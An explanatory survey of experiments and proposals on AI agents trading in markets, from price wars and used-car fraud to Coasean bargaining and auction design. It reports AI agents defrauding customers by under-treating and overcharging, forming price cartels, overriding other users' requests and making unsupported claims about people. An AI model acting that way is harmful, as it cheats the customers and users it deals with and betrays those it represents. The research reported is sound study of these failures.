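The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than the model the agents ran on. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay less.

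The setting was friendly because the participants were colleagues spending the company's money. The number of deals also does not measure their quality. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, the kind of mistake Hadfield and Koh had worried about.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured the problem more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and the agents agreed with their owners about which of any two was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The trading went well, and the results fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions, and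 the model again made more difference than the instructions. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, adds that agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took a book their owner liked less so that everyone would go home with one.

Slow haggling also reduces the gains from trade. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer and a seller with private information reached agreement in 98–99% of cases and captured about 95% of the possible surplus. However, they took about three rounds, compared with one or two for ideal bargainers. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal, they captured only about 66% of the surplus. Struski and colleagues saw a similar loss in the double auction, where some agents were still making small concessions when trading closed. LLM agents accepted too soon when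 offers arrived one at a time from strangers, but too late when they could keep asking for a little more.

### Five shops and a price war

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studied what happens when AI sellers bear the consequences of their prices. Five firms, all running the same model, sell one identical good for 365 simulated days. Each morning a firm chooses its price and how much stock to buy at $1 per unit. About 30 customers come each day, and each buys from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen firms. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in overheads plus a daily tax of 5% of its cash. A firm that runs out of money closes permanently.

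They ran this market three times with each of three models. In the main version, customers compared three firms:

| | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final price, as a multiple of the unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms kept undercutting one another until they were selling at a loss. Thirteen of the 15 failed, and a lone survivor typically raised its price to more than three times the cost. The GPT-5.4 firms followed a similar course, while the Sonnet firms found a price that kept all of them in business. Karten and colleagues conclude that the collapse depends on how the model sets prices as well as on the market rules. That seems right, but firms in the same market tend to fail together, so three runs per model is a very small sample.

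The rules do make the market unforgiving. Because of the tax and the overheads, a firm that sells nothing runs out of cash on day 51, and so does a firm that sells any amount at exactly $1. If all five firms shared the customers equally, each would have to charge at least $1.33 just to cover its overheads. But customers do not divide themselves equally. With five different prices and plenty of stock, daily sales would average:

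| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Undercutting wins no sales when each customer looks at only one firm. But when customers compare all five, a firm that charges even a cent more than the cheapest sells nothing that day, and a few weeks without sales will bankrupt it. Bankruptcies therefore became harder to prevent as customers compared more sellers. When they compared all five, some failures were almost certain regardless of the firms' dispositions, because that market rarely supports more than one firm at a time.

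### Why this is the opposite of collusion

Sellers that keep prices above the competitive level pass up price cuts that would earn them more today, whereas the firms in the price war made cuts that lost them money. High prices hurt customers from the start. A price war gives customers a bargain for a while at the sellers' expense, though some trades may waste resources, since a person who values a good at 95 cents might buy one that cost a dollar to make. When sellers then close, those left can charge what they like, so customers can end up paying far more than the good costs, as they can when sellers keep prices high from the start.

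The same model can push prices too low in one market and too high in another. Karten and colleagues mention another simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, in which leading models formed price cartels. Remedies for one failure can worsen the other. Helping customers compare sellers makes it harder to keep prices high, but it intensified the price war. A promise never to follow a rival's price down would stop the war, but it would also help a cartel keep its members from undercutting each other.

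Karten and colleagues instructed some firms to hold a price above their full costs whatever the others did, and to review their own best days before deciding. When customers looked at one firm each, instructing three of the five firms was enough to reduce the bankruptcy rate to 13–20%. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT-5.4 firms still failed with three instructed, which for GPT-5.4 was worse than with none. The rate for Gemini fell to 7% only when all five firms had the instruction. When customers compared all five firms, failure was widespread for every model, even when every firm had the instruction.

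Training helped more. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to make a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, a steadier seller. During training, the share of its firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and prices stayed near $2. The survival rate of untrained competitors also rose, from zero to 68%, because the trained firms no longer followed their prices down. However, these runs lasted only 32 days, and the competitors were always copies of the original model.

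The trained model also ranked first of 20 on the researchers' overall measure, scoring 0.79 out of 1, against 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. The measure rewards profit, steady prices, few bankruptcies and resistance to fraud. The part labelled welfare is the market's survival rate. No part of the score falls when customers pay more, so a stable cartel could score very well. Charging $2 for something that costs $1.33 to supply, including overheads, may be a fair return for staying open, but the experiment has no competitive benchmark for judging that.

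### Sellers with many names

Karten and colleagues built a market in which a cheat can escape the penalty for cheating by returning under a new name. Twelve sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. A car in mint condition is worth $50,000 and a poor one $5,000, but only the seller knows a car's condition. One dishonest owner runs several of the sellers, describes poor cars as good ones, and replaces any seller whose ratings fall too low. A buyer who pays $30,000 for a poor car loses $25,000.

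George Akerlof's paper on used cars, or "lemons", showed that buyers who cannot judge quality may stop paying for it, which drives good sellers out. The LLM buyers protected themselves fairly well from outright fraud. When three of the 12 sellers were dishonest, they received less than 5% of the money. When nine were dishonest, they received 10–17%, and Gemini 3 Flash buyers lost less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 buyers. But purchases fell from about ten per round to about six. Some of that decline was due to mistrust, as Akerlof would have predicted, and some was probably because only three honest sellers remained.

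Buyers made no systematic use of seller ratings, although honest sellers' ratings stayed nearly perfect while dishonest sellers' fell to around half. Instructing buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's rating cut dishonest sellers' share of the money by about 30% when they made up half the market. It also brought buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Training the small model for this task raised the share of fraudulent listings it recognised only from 88% to 92%, though it faced more dishonest sellers after training. It was also cautious, buying from honest sellers only 17–33% of the time.

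### When only the seller knows what the buyer needs

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested GPT-5.1 in a market where buyers may never learn whether the service they paid for was necessary, as can happen with medical treatment or car repairs. Someone who buys a car, by contrast, discovers its quality after the sale. Economists had already tried the same experimental design on people.

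Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away gets 1.6. Honest treatment, which gives each customer the cheapest cure for their problem, costs 4 on average and creates a surplus of 6 per customer. An expert who gives everyone the cheap treatment cures only half of them on average, so the surplus per customer is 5 − 2 = 3.

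In markets that lasted a single round, experts without special instructions set prices so high that no customers came. Making experts liable for a cure brought every customer in. A milder rule lets customers verify which treatment they received, so an expert cannot give the cheaper one and bill for the more expensive one. This should be enough, because customers can tell from the two prices what the expert has to gain. For example, at prices of 3 and 7, the expert makes a profit of 1 from either treatment and has no reason to cheat.

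GPT-5.1 customers instead responded to how high the prices were and ignored what the gap between them implied about the experts' incentives. When experts charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, they stood to make 2 from the cheap one and only 1 from the other, yet every customer went to them. Experts instructed to maximise their own payoff charged about 5 and 9, which would have made them 3 either way, and no customer went to them.

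Over 16 rounds, experts lowered their prices and most customers joined the market. The fraud continued. The table compares people with GPT-5.1 agents when customers could neither verify the treatment nor recognise an expert they had used before:

| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated aim | GPT-5.1 experts who care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who took part | 73% | 77% | 100% |
| Big problems that got the cheap treatment | 73% | almost 100% | 2% |
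| Overcharging | 79% | 62% | 4% |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 4.37 |
| Customers per expert with any business | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Expert's average profit | 2.36 | 2.04 | −0.01 |
| Customer's average profit | 1.21 | 1.61 | 5.55 |

People cheated often but not always, while the agents cheated on either nearly every big problem or hardly any, depending on one sentence in the experts' instructions. The AI customers also mostly chose the cheapest expert, so one expert often had most of the market.

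Erlei and Meub report that markets of AI agents with no stated aim were more efficient than markets of people, at 47% against 13%. These percentages are not comparable because they are measured from different baselines. Human experts received 1.6 in any round without a customer, while AI experts received nothing. The combined earnings of an expert and a customer were nearly the same, at 3.57 among people and 3.65 among the agents.

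Rules that restrained people had little effect on the agents. Verification cut the human experts' under-treatment from 73% to 53%, but GPT-5.1 experts with no stated aim still gave the cheap treatment for every big problem. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds produced mixed results. In one version, customers kept visiting self-interested experts who cheated them, and each group earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 it could have earned if customers had not visited any experts.

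Instructing experts to be fair removed most of the fraud, but in markets without rules it also removed their profit, so few owners would choose it. Verification may change that, because under that rule fair experts made 0.85 per round, while those with no stated aim made 0.69. However, the two kinds never competed in the same market, so it is uncertain whether honest experts would win customers from dishonest ones. Erlei and Meub tested only GPT-5.1, and the rule might work as theory predicts with a model that responds better to incentives.

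### One agent each, or one for everybody

None of these experiments compares a market of agents with a single agent that decides for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026) made that comparison with recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The simulated users had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. Larger teams stalled, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

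The tasks were small and everyday, and one agent could easily take in what every user wanted. Hayek thought no planner could do this for a whole economy, so the result does not carry over to large markets. The separate agents also had no prices to guide them. They did better at sharing a budget when they had a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. With the food orders, it helped to stop any agent from ordering until it had read its messages, a rule that might also suit shoppers who pay for the first offer they see.

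## Proposals for an economy of AI agents: free bargaining or designed rules

Researchers wrote the rules of the marketplaces in the previous section, but if AI agents begin to trade widely, someone will have to decide how many such rules their economy needs. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes relatively few, arguing that agents will make bargaining so cheap that people can settle most conflicts over noise, traffic and pollution themselves. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. Others want designed auctions, registers of agents, or elected governments that correct bad outcomes of bargaining.

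In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck takes a shortcut down a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent announces a price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of another route. Today, such a deal would take more effort to arrange than it is worth, so a city either bans trucks from the street or lets them all through.

### Coase's claim and its conditions

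The argument rests on Ronald Coase, whose remedy for factory smoke came up in the opening section. Coase's claim is that if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the best use of a resource, whoever starts with the right to it. Suppose the fumes from one trip do $5 of harm to the family:

| | The family has a right to clean air | The trucking firm has a right to drive through |
|---|---|---|
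| A detour costs the firm $3 | The truck takes the detour | The family pays the firm between $3 and $5, and the truck takes the detour |
| A detour costs the firm $8 | The firm pays the family between $5 and $8, and the truck drives through | The truck drives through |

The truck's route depends only on whether the detour costs more than the harm. The right determines who pays.

For this to work, the law must make clear who holds the right. The two sides must be able to find each other, agree and enforce the deal for almost nothing, and they must reach every deal that would benefit both. How much each side values the right must also not depend on who starts with it. Krier accepts that this last condition often fails. A poor family might refuse to give up clean air for less than $10 but be able to pay only $2 for it. If a detour costs the firm $5, the truck takes it when the family holds the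 right and drives through when the firm does.

Krier therefore treats the starting rights as a constitutional choice, made through existing law and democratic politics. The state would also run the courts that enforce deals, and would ban acts that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen. It might pay for basic agents for people who cannot afford them. So even the most market-minded of these proposals relies on a good deal of central design.

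### What private information takes away

The table assumes that the family and the firm strike every worthwhile deal. But only the family knows how much the fumes bother it, and only the firm knows the cost of its detour, so each can gain by exaggerating. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this can prevent worthwhile deals, however easy it is to negotiate.

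They considered one seller with one item and one buyer. Each knows their own figure (the seller's cost or the buyer's value) but only the likely range of the other's. They asked whether any bargaining procedure could meet four conditions:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and never when the cost is higher.
- Each side does best by reporting its true figure if the other does so too.
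- Each side, knowing its own figure, expects not to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

If the two ranges overlap and every figure within them is possible, no procedure can meet all four.

To see why, suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A buyer with a value of $61 could pretend it was $60, make the same trades at the same prices, and gain a dollar more each time than a $60 buyer would. An honest $61 buyer must therefore expect to gain more than a $60 buyer, by about a dollar times the chance that the $60 buyer trades. If every worthwhile trade happens, that chance is 60%. Adding up these steps from a value of zero shows that a $60 buyer must expect to gain at least $18, and that the average over all buyers must be at least $16.67. The same reasoning gives at least $16.67 for sellers. But trade produces only $16.67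 on average for both sides together, so an outsider would have to contribute at least another $16.67.

Without a subsidy, the best procedure gives up the least valuable trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this example it trades only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from ¼ to 1, where d is the gap between value and cost. This comes to 9/64, compared with a possible 1/6, or about 84%. Simpler rules do a little worse:

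| Rule | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever value exceeds cost (impossible without a subsidy) | $16.67 | 100% |
| Trade when value exceeds cost by $25 | $14.06 | 84% |
| Trade at a fixed price of $50 if both agree | $12.50 | 75% |
| The seller names a price and the buyer takes it or leaves it | $12.50 | 75% |

An ordinary bargaining game can reach the 84%. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus $8.33. With a cost of $40 and a value of $70, they name $51.67 and $55 and trade at $53.33. If the value is $60 instead, the buyer offers $48.33 and they miss a trade worth $20.

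Faster or longer negotiation does not help, and the reason applies directly to AI agents. Myerson and Satterthwaite imagine a coordinator who privately asks each side for its valuation and then plays the bargaining game for them as they would have. This coordinator can reach any result that bargaining can reach in equilibrium, so the limit on the coordinator also applies to every form of bargaining. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, accordingly describes private information as a fundamental transaction cost in Coase's tradition. This cost remains even when agents can exchange messages for free.

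Agents that told the truth would do better than the limit. If both named their true values and split the difference, they would make every worthwhile trade. But a buyer whose agent offered an honest seller only two-thirds of the true value would gain a third more on average, so owners would have a reason to replace honest agents with tougher ones. Hadfield and Koh therefore warn of a race to the bottom. People have always hired negotiators who are less eager to settle than they are. With AI they can choose a negotiator's attitude almost freely, and if both sides choose tough ones, deals fail.

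How much this weakens Krier's case depends on the alternative. If nobody negotiates today, 84% of the possible gain is a large improvement. The figure also varies with the range of likely values and costs. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) proves that the best feasible procedure always captures at least half the possible gain, and in some cases barely more. When both sides know that the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, as with a life-saving drug that is cheap to make, trading at a price in between captures all of the possible gain.

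People could also commit themselves in advance. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy, but in which someone who already knows what a trade is worth to them may expect to lose. The residents of a street and a trucking firm might agree to such a procedure for the next five years, before knowing how much each trip will matter to them. They would then need a rule to stop either side from leaving on days when it expects to lose.

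### When more traders help, and when they make it worse

The loss shrinks when many buyers and sellers trade the same thing, because each then has little influence over the price. For example, an auction that Preston McAfee designed in 1992 gives traders no reason to lie but sometimes discards the least valuable of the worthwhile trades, according to *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026). In the opening section's textbook market, the worthwhile trades were between buyers with values of $10 and $8 and owners with costs of $3 and $6. A simplified version of the auction drops the $8 buyer and the $6 owner and uses their figures as prices. The $10 buyer pays $8, the $3 owner receives $6, and the organiser keeps $2.

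Neither trader can get a better price by lying, because someone else's figure sets it. Losing the smaller of the two worthwhile trades reduces the surplus from $9 to $7, but with a hundred such trades, losing the smallest would hardly matter. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Babaioff, Cai and colleagues (2018) designed auctions that achieve a share of the possible gain approaching 100% as the market grows, and guarantee a fixed fraction of the best feasible result in small markets.

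Larger numbers have the opposite effect when a deal needs everyone's consent. Krier imagines a developer who must pay every nearby homeowner to agree to an ugly building. If each owner has a 90% chance of accepting a given offer, the chance that all accept is 35% on a street with ten owners but only 0.5% on a street with 50. An owner who could be persuaded may also hold out for more. *Myerson & Satterthwaite (1983)*, an online guide to the theorem, notes that Scott Kominers and Glen Weyl extended the result in 2012 to a buyer who must assemble something from several sellers.

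Krier's answer is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by inflating their figure because everyone receives the same price, but an owner whose figure sets that price can gain. Suppose three owners would accept $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. The common price has to be $40,000 to satisfy the third owner. If that owner claims to need $50,000, the deal still goes through and all three receive $10,000 more. Any owner's figure might turn out to set the price, so each has some reason to inflate it.

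A price that ignores the owners' figures would remove this temptation, but it would sometimes be too low for an owner who would have accepted a higher one. Krier suggests two further safeguards. Owners would pay an annual tax on the price they claim, so at 1% a claim of $10 million would cost $100,000 a year. And any group that blocked a project would have to compensate the people who lost out as a result. Both might work, but a public authority would have to impose them on people who object. The second also changes who holds the right, because an owner who must pay to stop a building no longer has a veto. That owner is in the same position as the family that has to buy clean air from the trucking firm.

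### The second-price auction and its organiser

In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, buyers submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each buyer's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them.

Suppose two agents want the last room in a hotel. It is worth $120 to the first agent's owner and $90 to the second's. If both bid truthfully, the first wins and pays the second's bid of $90. If the first had bid $100 instead, it would have paid the same price, but it would have lost the room if the rival had bid $110. Bidding $150 would make a difference only if the rival had bid between $120 and $150, and the agent would then pay more than the room is worth. Truthful bidding is therefore best whatever the rival does, so an agent does not need to predict what others will do. It still has to know what the room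 is worth to its owner, which was the main difficulty in Anthropic's book exchange.

The rule works only if someone designs and polices the auction:

- The bids must stay sealed. A hotel that saw them could add a fake bid of $119 and charge the winner $119.
- Bidders must not collude. If the second agent agreed to bid $10 in return for a favour, the first would pay $10. Copies of the same model might find such an agreement easy to reach.
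- The payment must not go to a losing bidder. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two holiday-booking agents, one of which gives way and receives compensation from the other. If the auction price went to the loser, the second agent could bid $110 instead of $90 and collect $110.

The seller also has private information, so the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified returns. If the empty room costs the hotel nothing and bidders' values are equally likely to be any amount up to $100, the hotel earns most by refusing bids below $50. The room then stays empty half the time with one bidder, a quarter of the time with two, and only 3% of the time with five. Competition among bidders removes most of the waste, even though the hotel still refuses bids below $50.

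### Agent economies by accident and on purpose

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade. They classify these economies by whether they arise deliberately or by accident, and by whether their boundary with the human economy is open or closed. Microsoft's simulated marketplace and Anthropic's Project Deal were both deliberate, but Microsoft's was closed because its restaurants were fictional, while Project Deal was more open because people took home real goods. If nobody acts, Tomašev and colleagues expect an accidental, open economy, which in practice would just be AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

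Their main worry about an open boundary is that a crash among AI agents could spread to wages and savings, as the flash crash of 2010 spread from one futures market to individual shares. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, would partly insulate the human economy. They admit that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to carry out real transactions, such as booking hotels. How open the boundary is also depends on everyone's combined choices. A single firm that kept its agents inside a sandbox would lose business to firms that did not, and would do little to protect anyone else.

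Within the boundary, they propose auctions to share out resources fairly and "mission economies" that direct large amounts of computing power towards social goals. Neither settles questions that markets usually leave open. An auction favours whoever has the most to spend, so its fairness depends on what each agent starts with, and a mission economy needs someone to choose the mission and decide what counts as progress. Both proposals use market methods to pursue goals that people have already chosen.

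They also warn that better agents will negotiate better deals for their owners, and that constant high-speed negotiation could compound the advantage. Krier expects competition to protect users, because people will abandon agents that serve them badly. That assumes people can tell when they are badly served, and the participants with weaker agents in Project Deal did not seem to notice.

### Identity, liability and shared mistakes

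Markets among people depend on institutions so familiar that economists rarely mention them. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and that credit ratings would be impossible if people had no legal identity. AI agents have no equivalent of legal identity, so one that cheats can return under a new name, as the dishonest sellers did in the used-car experiment.

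One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for what it does. But the law seldom holds people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen, and an owner who tells an agent only to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it will do. The alternative is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation. It would then need its own assets, which a court could seize.

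Designing records involves similar choices. A permanent record deters cheating but could also exclude an agent for a single accident or drive all the business to a few agents with long histories. Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents that work in fields such as law and finance. They raise these as open questions and don't recommend one set of rules.

Registration would not solve the problem of shared mistakes. Suppose 10,000 agents buy groceries, and each independently overvalues or undervalues a bag of tomatoes by $1, with equal probability. Their average error is typically about one cent, so the price still reflects what people want. If all 10,000 run the same model and it overvalues tomatoes by $1, the average error is $1, and farmers will plant too many. Buyers and sellers could not fix this by bargaining, because neither side knows that the price is wrong.

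Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues add in *The Coasean Singularity* that making bargaining easier can create externalities. When an agent can write a tailored job application with almost no effort, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Employers could previously judge applicants' interest partly by the effort they put into applying. Platforms may respond by charging for each post or application, and Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets sites charge agents for each page they fetch. These charges act as Pigou's taxes, but companies set them instead of governments.

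Shahidi and colleagues also see opportunities for better design. The clearing house for doctors needs ranked lists, and few people could rank thousands of jobs. An agent that knew its owner's tastes could do so, and clearing houses might then replace the simple recommendations that most hiring and dating sites now use. How well an agent serves its user also depends on who supplies it. A shopping site's agent will know the site's products well, but may steer customers towards whatever the site prefers to sell.

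### Markets under democratic government

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend a combination of markets and elected governments that correct market failures. They ask whether the standard arguments for markets would still hold in an age of advanced AI and space settlement, a much more distant future than the other proposals cover.

They argue that prices both draw information out of people and combine it, and they accept that AI may learn to do the combining without a market. But much of what people know about their own wants emerges only when they have to choose between real goods at real prices, so even a planner with unlimited computing power would lack that information. This is a better defence of Hayek than the claim that planners can't process enough data, though it depends on people continuing to make the choices.

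Goldstein and Salib describe externalities as bargaining failures, and expect them to shrink as AI makes it cheaper to verify quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. They treat transaction costs and missing information as one problem, but AI may make it much easier to check the quality of a car while buyers and their agents still have a strong incentive to hide the most they would pay for it. Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a perfect planner could not improve on a market without failures. This follows from the first welfare theorem, but leaves open how many failures will remain.

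In their proposal, voters can impose taxes, break up monopolies and redistribute income, so bargaining does not have to fix everything. They also recognise the problem of holdouts, and prefer medium-sized property holdings to ownership split among many people.

Elections are more vulnerable than markets to a rich person who runs a million agents. In a market, that person is only a very active trader, but they could decide an election if each agent had a vote. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to agents that only carry out someone's wishes. Agents with their own goals might be allowed to vote, with a cap on their total share of the vote, and would need legal rights and duties so that the law could give them reasons to behave well.

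### A market inside an AI system

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built the kind of computational market that Miller and Drexler hoped for. Its agents all run on the same language model and differ only in their written instructions. Each has a condition that determines when it may act, a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money.

At every step of a task, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first. The last agent to act receives a reward that depends on the result. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 8, and the reward for a correct answer is 10:

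| | Pays | Receives | Profit if the answer is right | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Executor | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Verifier | 8 | 10 or nothing | 2 | −8 |

A verifier that keeps accepting bad work goes bankrupt, and the executor then loses its customer. Over many tasks, the reward for good results passes back to the agents that made them possible, without anyone judging each step.

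Every agent also pays rent periodically, and the system deletes any that run out of money. It creates replacements by varying the instructions of the richest agents or revising the instructions of agents that failed. It sets a new agent's bid just above its competitors' bids so that the agent gets at least one chance to act.

The best-known result is in mathematics. A group built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 15.9% of problems correctly at first and 57.0% after training in its best run. Its average after training was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent using the same model. The group was at some disadvantage because its members could write only short outputs. When the researchers made the rent ten times higher, or the rewards much larger or smaller, the group's average fell to between 39% and 42%.

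A test on financial research gives a better idea of which parts of the market matter:

| | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copying successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without revising failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 percentage points, which is less than one question in a test of 20. Removing either method of creating new agents lowered it far more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from selection among competing instructions, which is closer to evolution than to Hayek's price system. Prices help determine which agents survive, but they do not let agents respond to changing scarcity, because an agent's bid never changes after its creation and the researchers switch off all payments during testing.

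The system has no central manager, but Qi and colleagues designed much of it centrally, including the rewards, the rent, the starting roles and the rules for replacing agents. They prove that agents that bid more than they contribute eventually go bankrupt, but a cartel whose members profit together can survive and may become a monopoly.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the groups had only 10 to 17 agents and that the team has not yet compared the market with a single model given the same computing. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a much smaller test that recorded costs, compared three arrangements on 15 tasks. A market of three models scored 7.2 out of 10 for $1.34, a strong model alone scored 7.2 for $1.69, and a strong model managing three others scored 6.7 for $5.33. The market did best on reasoning problems, where another model could try again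 after a failure, and the lone model did best on coding. The models were poor at judging their own abilities, so their bids were unreliable, and four of the market's 15 coding runs had no model to do the work.

### Whether agents with fixed goals discover anything

The sharpest objection to these proposals comes from the Austrian school of economics, to which Hayek belonged. Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* argues that two programs with fixed goals can only reach a price that those goals already implied. Human buyers and sellers find out what something is worth to them by trading, and entrepreneurs notice opportunities that nobody had put into words. On this view, an economy of agents is closer to central planning than to a market, because people set the agents' goals in advance, as planners set production targets.

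The article wrongly treats bargaining between agents as a game in which everything is known, when each agent knows only its own owner's wishes. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied this situation, and in it the other side does learn something new from the price reached. The comparison with planning is also weak, since a planner sets one list of targets for everybody, while millions of owners would each set their own.

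Agents with fixed goals can also discover methods they were not given. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, agents had to arrange calculations efficiently on a computer chip. Their reward depended only on speed and energy use, and they could not decide that some other aim mattered more, but they repeatedly arrived at a layout that experts already knew to be effective.

The objection is much stronger when applied to people's preferences. Someone who visits houses may learn that a garden matters more to them than a short commute. If an agent chooses from a list of preferences written beforehand, its owner never finds this out, and the price of gardens reflects what people used to think they wanted. Knowledge Problem, a blog that shares Hayek's outlook, likewise predicts that learning people's preferences will become the main bottleneck once agents can transact easily. Shahidi and colleagues,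 who are more hopeful, describe an agent that notices a buyer lingering over houses near parks and asks about it, which could also help the buyer learn what they want.

Mises Wire also warns that sellers will learn to satisfy an agent's scoring system instead of improving their goods. It cites online advertising, where programs have long done both the buying and the selling and where, by its figures, fraud consumes 20–30% of spending. This is good evidence that automated buyers are easy to fool when they cannot check what they receive, but weaker evidence about discovery, because people also struggle to tell whether anyone looked at an advertisement.

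The article's remedy is to require human approval for important trades. That would keep people learning from their choices, but it would also bring back some of the effort that Krier hopes to eliminate. The added effort would be small for someone buying a house, who would want to see it anyway, but too great for a single truck delivery that passes a hundred homes.
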